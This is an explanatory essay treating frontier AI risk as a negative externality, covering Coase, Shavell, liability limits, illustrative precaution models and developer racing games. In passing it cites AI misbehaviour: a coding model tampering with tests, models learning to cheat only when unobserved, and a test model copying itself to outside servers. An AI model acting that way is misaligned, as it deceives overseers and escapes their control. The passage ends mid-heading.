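# Frontier AI Risk as a Negative Externality and the Case for Mandatory Precautions

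## What does it mean to call frontier AI risk an externality?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a terrorist prepare a biological weapon, and a model could also do serious damage that nobody intended. Developers already spend money to prevent such outcomes, but many economists and AI researchers, and some developers, argue that they will keep spending too little unless the law requires more, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Economists call such a cost a negative externality.

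### Externalities, public goods and collective action

A negative externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who did not choose the activity and are not paid to bear it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, uses the example of a bakery whose noise harms its neighbours. The baker pays for flour and wages, so those costs affect the price of bread and the choice of equipment, but the neighbours' lost sleep affects neither. Customers will not correct this by themselves, since a noisy bakery can sell more cheaply and one purchase hardly changes the noise. Internalising the cost means making the baker bear it, for example through a tax equal to the harm, as the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in the 1920s.

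A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by, and because nobody can charge them for it, private sellers have little reason to install one.

In a collective-action problem, each party does better by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. When the front rows at a concert stand up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, until everyone is standing with the same view as before and nobody gains by sitting down alone.

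All of these ideas apply to precaution in AI, which covers anything a developer does at its own expense to lower the chance or size of harm, such as testing a model, guarding its files against theft, filtering dangerous answers or delaying a release. The resulting safety is partly a public good, and the remaining risk is an externality. A developer that takes more care than its rivals is like the person who sits down at a concert while others stand. The two labels differ in where they place responsibility, because an externality has a source, such as the baker who makes the noise, whereas nobody in particular is at fault when a public good such as a street lamp is missing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty and warns that the call for broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states.

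### The argument and its weak points

Set out in steps, the case for mandatory precautions runs as follows.

1. If a frontier model causes large harm, by accident or through misuse, most of the harm falls on people other than its developer.
2. The developer does not pay for most of that harm.
3. Precaution costs the developer money and time.
4. A developer that weighs only its own costs and benefits therefore takes less precaution than would be best for everyone.
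5. The law should therefore require more.

The claims about who suffers, who pays and what precaution costs are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. If they are true, ordinary economic reasoning implies that the developer will take too little precaution, provided that profit guides the developer and that more precaution would reduce the harm. The conclusion about the law needs a further argument.

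*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies keep the private gains from frontier development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about when to release a model or how far to scale it up. Courts can make a company pay for damage afterward, but only up to what it owns. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, points out that victims bear the rest.

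The cost of precaution is easier to observe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons. He put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models for users. Delaying a release can cost more than the computing needed for such precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that holds back a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

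Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, expressed the resulting shortfall as an inequality in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the Australian Treasury published. If *M* is the effort that goes into reducing risk, then

MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*),

where MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes the effort. The social optimum is the point at which one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone. A developer that counts only its own losses stops before reaching it, by a distance that economists have tried to calculate in formal models.

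Extinction is an awkward case for the claim that harm falls on others, because if an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too. That gives them a reason for care that the owner of a polluting factory lacks. One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* asked why a chief executive who values survival, and who believes that dangerous AI is near, would keep putting money into more capable models. Developers do bear part of an extinction risk, but an executive who weighs a small chance of death against a fortune may still ignore some eight billion other deaths, and a catastrophe that killed a million strangers might not harm the developer at all. The objection also suggests that developers may be careless because they misjudge the danger. Research into what the models will do would address that ignorance, and developers may well need it in addition to the charge or rule that would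 correct an externality.

AI also brings benefits to people who do not pay for them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes how much of an activity a firm undertakes from how much care it takes. A motorist, for example, chooses both how far to drive and how cautiously. Unpaid benefits are a reason to build more AI, but they do not offset the unpaid harm when a firm decides how carefully to build it. The exception is a precaution that consists of delay, since a late release also postpones the benefits.

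Even if developers take too few precautions, a legal mandate is justified only if officials can identify precautions that work, these cost less than the harm they prevent, and no cheaper remedy would do as well. Amodei's change of position shows that this is a separate judgement. In January 2026 he called the temptation to drop classifiers "a classic negative externalities problem" that no company could solve alone, yet he wanted legislation to begin with disclosure requirements. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for mandatory testing by outside parties and a government power to block a model's release. His account of developers' incentives had not changed, but he had come to think that the risks were definite enough for a law to target. The same essay gives the reasons for hesitating: regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, and a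 technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

### Customers, bystanders and attackers

Not every harm from AI is an externality in the full sense. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, sorts accidents by whether the victim is a customer of the firm or a bystander, and by size. His examples for frontier AI are these:

| | Victim is a customer | Victim is a bystander |
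|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer suffers minor harm after taking a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare (over $100 million) | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's core platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

Market pressure limits harm to customers to some extent. A buyer who expects a product to cause trouble will pay less for it, so the seller loses money by neglecting safety even if no court intervenes. This pressure is weaker when buyers can't judge a product's safety, and few customers can inspect a frontier model, though a firm's reputation can supply some of the missing information. Bystanders can't apply this pressure because they buy nothing from the developer. A single failure can harm both groups. When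 a coding agent brings down a client's platform, the client is a customer and can renegotiate or leave, but the people who depended on the platform are bystanders.

The case for mandatory precautions is therefore strongest for large harms to outsiders, and weakest for the everyday unreliability that paying customers already punish. Precautions would also do little about some of the harms people fear from AI. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Job losses, one of the systemic risks, can come from models that work as intended, and neither testing nor better security would prevent them.

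Misuse raises a different difficulty from accidents because somebody else intends the harm. A developer can reasonably say that the person who releases a pathogen is to blame. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) examines a similar defence. After a man raised a wall beside his neighbour's house, the neighbour's chimneys began to smoke into the rooms. The appeal judges held that the neighbour caused the nuisance by lighting fires. Coase replied that both men caused it, since the smoke required both the wall and the fires, and that both should count the damage as a cost when deciding what to do. An attack that depends on a model's help likewise requires both the attacker and the help. Punishing attackers is plainly right, but a filter on the model may prevent an attack that the threat of punishment would not, and the developer decides whether to pay for the filter.

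### Why the people at risk cannot bargain with developers

Coase's paper is better known for an argument that seems to make laws about externalities unnecessary. It discusses an English case from 1879, in which a confectioner had used heavy mortars and pestles in his London kitchen for decades. A doctor next door then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and found that the noise kept him from listening to patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase observed that the two men could still have made a deal, and that if bargaining were costless, the court's decision would not affect whether the confectioner kept using the mortars.

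Suppose the machinery adds £100 a year to the confectioner's income and takes £60 from the doctor's. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can buy his permission for any sum between £60 and £100, and both men gain. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will offer at most £60 for silence, and the confectioner will refuse. The machinery runs in either case, and the legal rule determines only whether the confectioner pays the doctor. If the figures were reversed, the machinery would stop under either rule.

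If bargaining were costless, people who fear a dangerous AI model could pay its developer to be careful, or sell the developer permission to be careless, and the right amount of precaution would result. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". The parties have to find each other, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps it. Two neighbours can manage this, but nearly all of these steps fail with frontier AI.

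Billions of people are at risk, and none of them knows which model from which company might hurt them. Anyone who paid for a safer model would also protect everyone else, so each person has a reason to wait for others to pay. Outsiders can hardly inspect the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers know what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. Developers also use internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Some of the people with the most to lose do not yet exist, and Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

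Private agreements also have to be enforceable. The doctor could go back to court if the confectioner broke his word. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, who applied Coase to AI, thought insecure property rights were a bigger obstacle than the cost of negotiating, because an AI system that seized control could destroy the governments that enforce agreements. Even without a takeover, a promise to compensate the victims of a catastrophe is worth little if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* itself argues that private deals may settle a dispute over a bakery's noise but not a whole city's air pollution, and that no single government can solve global pollution such as greenhouse gases.

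Coase's reasoning complicates the case for mandatory precautions, because when several parties contribute to a harm, the developer may not be the one who can prevent it most cheaply. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Requiring such companies to screen their orders would reduce the danger from AI-assisted attacks without changing any AI model. Amodei supports that requirement in addition to safeguards on models.

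### Who makes the argument now

The broadest statement of the problem comes from a review of the science by Bengio and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its section on "Market failures" explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when a model enables people to create sexual images of someone without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. Competition also penalises firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, governments face similar pressure from other governments, and it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope. The review is cautious, saying that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and it makes no policy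 recommendations. It supports the externality argument up to the claim that companies underinvest in safety, and leaves the question of law open.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks within their own knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the period to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

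Assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce risk, both figures fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The experts therefore thought that ordinary precautions would reduce the risks considerably, and the economic argument depends on this being true.

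The experts rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They placed the main responsibility for addressing those risks on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. But they did not think that developers escape all the costs. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to liability, damaged reputations and regulatory action.

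Saeri and colleagues infer that developers take too little care, but the Delphi study did not include that question. They reason that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society at large receives the benefit. The study is also not independent of the international review. Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray each led a chapter of the review and co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the study's authors also served as its experts.

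### How large the risk has to be

Other people put the probabilities far lower. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most, rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study used one million. For extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Leigh also cites a collection of individual estimates, the lowest of which is zero.

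The externality argument holds however this dispute is settled, because it requires only that the expected harm to others is greater than zero and that a precaution would reduce it. If a loss of $100 billion would fall entirely on outsiders, the expected harm is $20 billion at a probability of 20% and $10 million at 0.01%. A developer that ignores the loss is ignoring a real cost in both cases, but the amount of precaution that cost can justify depends on the probability. A $50 million testing programme that halves the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected harm at the higher probability, far more than it costs, but only $5 million at the lower one.

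## How much safety would a profit-seeking developer choose on its own?

A developer with no competitors can test for as long as it likes without losing customers to a rival. Its choices therefore show how much of the shortfall in precaution comes from the externality alone, rather than from competition.

### One firm and one possible accident

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, such as a burst water main that floods a stranger's basement. In his example, an accident does 100 of damage, and the injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The last column below, which is not in Shavell's example, shows an injurer who owns only 50 and so cannot lose more.

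| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Expected cost to an injurer who owns 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces expected harm by only 2. An injurer who must pay for all the damage faces the same total costs as society, so they also choose moderate care. The injurer who owns 50 takes no care, because moderate care costs 3 and reduces what they can expect to pay in damages by only 2.5.

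The same reasoning works when a firm can spend any amount. Let *x* be spending on precaution, *p*(*x*) the chance of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and *H* the total harm a catastrophe would do, including harm to the firm. Society wants the smallest possible value of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

The firm wants the smallest possible value of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

where *L* is the loss it expects to bear itself if the catastrophe happens. In both cases spending should continue until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss. Since *L* is smaller than *H*, and each further dollar of precaution usually achieves less than the one before, the firm stops sooner.

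An illustrative example gives a sense of the possible gap. The figures are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is

*p*(*x*) = 1% × e^(−*x*),

with *x* in billions of dollars. The risk starts at 1%, and each further billion removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. With no precaution, the expected harm is $100 billion. The next dollar of precaution saves 100e^(−*x*) dollars, which falls to exactly one dollar when *x* is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The social optimum is therefore to spend $4.6 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.01%.

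Now suppose the firm can lose at most $200 billion. The next dollar spent on precaution saves the firm only 2e^(−*x*) dollars in expectation, so the firm stops spending when that saving falls to one dollar, at *x* = ln 2, or about 0.69. It spends $690 million and leaves a risk of 0.5%, fifty times the risk at the social optimum. Another $3.9 billion of precaution would prevent $49 billion of expected harm but save the firm less than $1 billion.

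With this formula, the firm's risk is *H*/*L* times the best level, here 10,000/200, or 50 times. Doubling what the firm has at stake halves the remaining risk and adds only $690 million to the firm's spending. If the firm has less than $100 billion at stake, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar.

Other assumptions would give very different answers. If precaution were five times as expensive, so that removing 63% of the risk cost $5 billion, society should spend about $15 billion and the firm would spend nothing. If the risk started at 0.01% instead of 1%, the first dollar would just pay for itself, so spending nothing would be best for society as well as the firm. The model shows that the firm spends too little whenever the danger justifies more precaution than the firm's own losses do, but the size of the danger is an assumption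 of the model.

The firm also has to decide whether to build the model at all. In the original example, its spending on precaution and its own expected losses come to about $1.7 billion, so it will build any model that earns more than that. The cost to society is $5.6 billion even with the best level of precaution. The firm would therefore build a model that earns it $3 billion and benefits nobody else, although society would be better off without it.

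### Why the firm expects to lose less than the harm it does

Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds what it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Somebody with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may spend too little on running a nuclear plant safely, even though the plant could do billions of dollars of damage. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers must pay for any accident they cause however careful they were, those with few enough assets take no care at all, and above that point care rises with assets.

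The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less care than the court considers due. Taking due care removes the whole liability rather than just making it less likely, so an injurer may comply even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. In the AI example, due care would cost $4.6 billion, but the firm with $200 billion at stake would rather spend $690 million on care and risk the judgment, at a total expected cost of $1.7 billion. It would need about $3.7 trillion at stake before due care became cheaper.

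In theory, a lack of assets can also encourage care. Trout describes an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that money spent on precaution is money a bankrupt firm would otherwise have paid to its victims, so precaution costs the firm less than its full price. The discount is roughly the probability of the accident, or about a cent on the dollar at a risk of 1%, so the effect offers little protection against rare catastrophes. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest argue in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2006) that the effect can never produce excessive care where precaution reduces only the size of the harm.

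Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using mid-2025 figures, he found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, while many start-ups could not. He concluded that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. His conclusion may be right for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for $10 trillion of harm.

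Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the money a firm has now and leaves out the profits the firm hopes to earn later. The criticism is fair, so the $200 billion in the example should represent everything the owners could lose, including the value investors place on future profits.

A firm's expected loss is even smaller if it might never have to pay. Suppose the firm with $200 billion at stake expects to pay after only 30% of catastrophes. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is then $60 billion, and the first dollar it spends on precautions saves it only 60 cents on average. It therefore spends nothing, and the risk stays at 1%, a hundred times the social optimum.

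Victims may fail to recover their losses because they cannot trace the harm to its source. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts sometimes cannot establish causation even in controlled medical settings, and predicts that it will be harder to establish for AI systems that act on their own in many fields, unless developers keep thorough records of how they built them. Some harms have no single source. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of declining trust in what people read online, which would be hard to blame on any one company.

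Because courts need evidence of negligence, a firm may avoid looking for problems. Shavell observes that a company that starts investigating a possible safety improvement may create evidence that lets a court find it negligent for not going further. A developer that fears this may choose not to run a test. Public promises, by contrast, give a firm more reason to be careful. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards make it easier for a court to treat those standards as reasonable care. A company that ignores standards it has adopted has more to fear from a lawsuit than one that never adopted any.

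Victims who are dead or not yet born can't sue, and Askell and colleagues add that a large enough disaster might leave no court able to enforce a judgment. Governments can also reduce what a firm expects to lose. If officials consider an AI company essential to the economy or national security, they may rescue it with loans or contracts, or pay for the emergency response. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, so a developer would be unwise to count on it.

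Short time horizons also weaken the incentive to take precautions. An owner who discounts the future at 20% a year values a $200 billion loss ten years from now at about $32 billion today, which in the example is too little to justify any precaution. Start-ups may look no further ahead than their next funding round. Trout argues that for many of their owners and managers, falling behind is a more vivid threat to the company's survival than a rare catastrophe.

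A firm can also spend too little on safety because it underestimates the risk. If the firm with $200 billion at stake believes that the risk starts at 0.5% when it starts at 1%, it spends nothing, even though it expects to pay everything it owns if a disaster happens. Trout considers overconfidence likely in a young industry with many start-ups.

### Customers who pay for reliability

The model has so far treated precaution as a pure cost, but customers who recognise a safer product will pay more for it.

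In an example from Shavell, a product costs 10 to make. Without care, each unit causes expected accident losses of 9, and care that costs 2 reduces those losses to 3. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, they add the expected losses to the price. The careless firm's product then costs them 10 + 9 = 19 and the careful firm's costs 12 + 3 = 15, so the careless firm loses its customers even without a court intervening. But if customers cannot tell the two products apart, no firm gains by spending the extra 2. And if the victims are strangers, customers compare only the prices, 10 and 12, and buy from the careless firm.

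Frontier AI has some well-informed customers. Shavell expects commercial buyers to judge risks better than ordinary consumers, because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities. Trout notes that anyone can look up how often competing models make up facts, and that a company that solved this problem would gain a substantial advantage. But he also reports doubts that businesses can foresee the consequences of using a complex AI system throughout their operations.

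Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a formal model of how far such customers might discipline a developer. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to run their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a loss of reputation, while the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they compete for customers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

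*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of data used for safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for errors, and *β* describes how quickly more data reduces them.

An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equals 1, each aims for about one and a half times as much safety data as would maximise those profits. That is still slightly below the best level when consumers' gains from the market are included, though many agencies selling very similar services would exceed even that level. Competition does not always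 increase safety in the model, because additional agencies also reduce everyone's profits and therefore the return on investing in safety.

The frontier developer corresponds to the provider in this model. It benefits from safety only through the higher fees that agencies will pay for a better model, and it must share that gain with them. Suppose it captures half the gain under a flat subscription, its training data is only moderately relevant to the agencies' work (0.5 on Tsoy's measure of transfer), and the agencies still do some training themselves. It then supplies only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more together, but they don't when each negotiates separately. The developer may therefore do too little safety training even when its paying customers bear all the costs of errors.

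Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as training data grows. The measure of market welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. Most importantly for catastrophic risk, every safety cost in Tsoy's model falls on a firm that buys from the provider, so the buyer will pay to reduce it. A travel agency has no similar reason to pay for protection against an AI system that helps somebody attack a power grid in another country. Tsoy's model supports the view that markets encourage reliability, but it gives no reason to expect them to encourage protection against harm to strangers.

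### Reputation and self-preservation

A scandal could still cost a developer far more than any court would. Trout's main example is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a public and regulatory backlash damaged the American industry's profits and slowed its growth. Its companies realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, so they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on their performance. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but adds that it depends on a government regulator that can revoke a plant's licence.

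Concern for reputation changed behaviour in this case, but only after the accident. It also gave companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement to prevent further publicity, and the case ended abruptly. A developer that cares about its reputation will avoid failures that people would notice and trace to it, which is a narrower aim than avoiding harm.

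The loss of reputation also cannot exceed the value of the company. The $200 billion loss in the example is already the firm's entire value, so a scandal could not add to it. If a scandal also hurts other developers, their losses are another cost that the responsible firm does not bear.

Executives have more to lose than their company if a disaster might kill them. Suppose they would together pay $100 billion to avoid it, and the firm adds this to the $200 billion it already has at stake. It would then spend $1.1 billion on safety instead of $690 million, and the risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.33%, which is still 33 times the social optimum. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers two developers whom the same catastrophe would ruin, and notes that a planner acting for society would count the ruin of both.

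Concern for other people could matter more than self-preservation. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, deliberately treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case and do not consider it realistic. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit may help make that true. If the firm in the example counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents of its own, it would act as if it had $1.18 trillion at stake. It would spend about $2.5 billion and leave a risk of 0.08%. That is much lower than the risk that would remain if executives feared only for their own lives, but still more than eight times the social optimum.

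### How much of the damage would users bear?

The case for relying on a developer's self-interest to prevent accidents caused by the AI system itself depends largely on who suffers when a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. People disagree about this, partly because they disagree about which familiar problem a misaligned model resembles.

On one view, a misaligned model is like a dishonest bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's employer is usually the first to lose money, so businesses pay for references, audits and supervision without waiting for a catastrophe. Similarly, a coding model that tampers with a test instead of fixing the program causes trouble for the customer who asked for the fix. Customers would complain, developers would lose sales, and research into the problem would pay for itself. Misalignment would therefore differ greatly from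 carbon emissions, which harm almost entirely people other than the emitter. Small failures would also give everyone time to learn before models became capable of much greater damage.

The opposing view is that the cheapest way to satisfy customers may not remove the danger. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating, the model may learn to cheat only when nobody will notice. Complaints would fall, and customers would see no reason to pay for a deeper solution. Each business would be acting sensibly, given the problems it could see, as it handed more of its work to such systems. A later failure could harm the whole of society, including people who had never used the model.

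The two sides disagree about whether the same remedy works for both small, visible failures and large, hidden ones. If it does, customers who pay to fix the small failures also protect everyone else. If a cheaper remedy fixes only the visible failures, customers will stop paying for safety once those are gone. Researchers could help settle this by checking whether training that stops a model from misbehaving in familiar tests also improves its behavior in situations the training did not cover.

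Even on the optimistic view, customer demand would lead to enough safety only if customers bore a large share of the harm. Suppose they would suffer a tenth of the $10 trillion loss, understood the risk perfectly and paid the developer the full value to them of reducing it. The developer would then have $1 trillion at stake, so it would spend $2.3 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.1%, ten times the socially optimal level. Customers also have limited assets. A bank whose AI agent disrupts the wider financial system can lose no more than the bank is worth, so it will not pay the developer to prevent damage beyond that.

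### When precaution also improves the product

Some precautions do earn money. Suppose that a fraction *r* of each dollar spent on precaution comes back through higher sales. The dollar then really costs the firm 1 − *r*, and the firm minimises

(1 − *r*)*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

If the extra sales reflect a real benefit to customers, society should subtract the same amount from the cost of precaution. The results below are based on the earlier figures, with $200 billion at stake.

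| Share of the cost recovered through sales | Firm's spending | Risk the firm leaves | Risk at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 billion | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | $1.4 billion | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 90% | $3.0 billion | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The firm's risk remains fifty times the social optimum in every row, because the socially optimal level of precaution also rises as precaution gets cheaper. But the absolute risk falls considerably. Moving from the firm's choice to the social optimum is worth about $45 billion when sales recover none of the cost of precaution, and only $4.5 billion when they recover 90% of it. If precaution paid for itself completely, a profit-seeking firm would invest in it without a law. As sales recover more of the cost, a legal requirement adds less benefit, and the cost of enforcing it could more easily outweigh that benefit.

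However, some precautions benefit a developer commercially much more than others. Training a model to follow instructions and to stop making up facts improves the product directly. Protecting a model's files from theft protects the company's most valuable property. Customers gain much less from classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Delaying a release for further testing postpones revenue, and refusing to release a dangerous capability may lose sales permanently. Trout argues that safety work aimed at rare catastrophes brings no substantial or reliable commercial advantage because such catastrophes are rare and uncertain.

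A profit-seeking developer will therefore favour the precautions that customers reward. Its safety spending may be large and growing quickly even if little of it goes to work that protects strangers. Trout finds some support for this in a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% of whom thought safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share gave one of these two answers, but fewer chose "much more". He infers that the field particularly neglects catastrophic risks. The survey is only indirect evidence of what developers spend, because it measured researchers' opinions.

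## Does competition between developers lower precaution or raise it?

A developer with rivals has to consider how each precaution affects its place in the market as well as its risk of an accident. Many researchers expect a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts precautions to avoid falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also produce a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes its rivals to match it. Which race occurs depends on how much a developer gains from being careless and how much of the danger it bears itself, as a two-firm game shows.

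### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If they take equal care, each gets 50. If only one is careless, it releases its models sooner and takes 80, leaving 20 for the careful firm. Each careless firm also adds an independent chance *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both firms with nothing. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| *r* | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless |
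|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 40% | 50 | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| 80% | 50 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

When *r* is 10%, a careless firm with a careful rival has a 90% chance of keeping its 80, so it expects 72. If both firms are careless, either keeps its payoff only if both avoid an accident, so each expects 81% of 50, or 40.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by being careless whatever its rival does, and both end up with 40.5 although each would have had 50 if both had been careful.

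At 40%, each firm prefers to match the other, since taking care yields 50 rather than 48 when its rival is careful, but only 12 rather than 18 when its rival is careless. Mutual care and mutual carelessness can therefore each last once established, and a firm does better by taking care only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will. At 80%, as at any level above 60%, a firm does better by taking care whatever its rival does. Below 37.5%, it always does better by being careless. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge.

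These are very high risks, but the prisoner's dilemma also holds at low ones. At a risk of 1%, a firm gains from being careless even if that raises its market share only from 50% to 51%.

Firms respond only to the risk they believe in and would bear themselves. If each careless firm adds a 40% chance of catastrophe, but only a quarter of catastrophes would ruin the firms, they face the payoffs in the 10% row. Underestimating the risk can have the same effect. Suppose one firm thinks the added risk is 10% and the other correctly puts it at 40%. The optimistic firm will be careless, and the better-informed firm then does best by being careless too.

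These payoffs leave out harm to outsiders. If a catastrophe also cost other people 1,000, two careless firms in the 10% case would impose an expected cost of 190 on them, nearly twice the value of the market, and the table would be the same. Suppose instead that a catastrophe would harm only outsiders. Against a careful rival, a firm would get 80 by being careless and 50 by being careful. Against a careless rival, it would get 50 by being careless and 20 by being careful. Two careless firms would get 50 each, the same as two careful firms, so they would lose nothing by racing. If precautions cost them anything, both would prefer to do without. An agreement between firms can solve their collective-action problem, but it gives them no reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on others.

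Askell and colleagues use a similar table to identify five conditions that help firms cooperate on safety:

- each firm trusts the other to take care;
- both gain a lot if both take care;
- a careful firm loses little if its rival is careless;
- a careless firm gains little at a careful rival's expense;
- both lose a lot if both are careless.

Small changes in these conditions can greatly change the result. In the 40% case, suppose a careless firm took 70 of the market instead of 80. Against a careful rival it would expect 42, less than the 50 it could get by taking care. A careful firm facing a careless rival would expect 18, the same as if it were careless too. Taking care would then never be the worse choice, so neither firm would need to be 75% confident that the other would take care.

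Drug companies also benefit from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also point out that being first may be worth less in AI than people assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research. If so, a firm has less to gain by cutting precautions to get ahead.

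### More rivals, and better-informed ones

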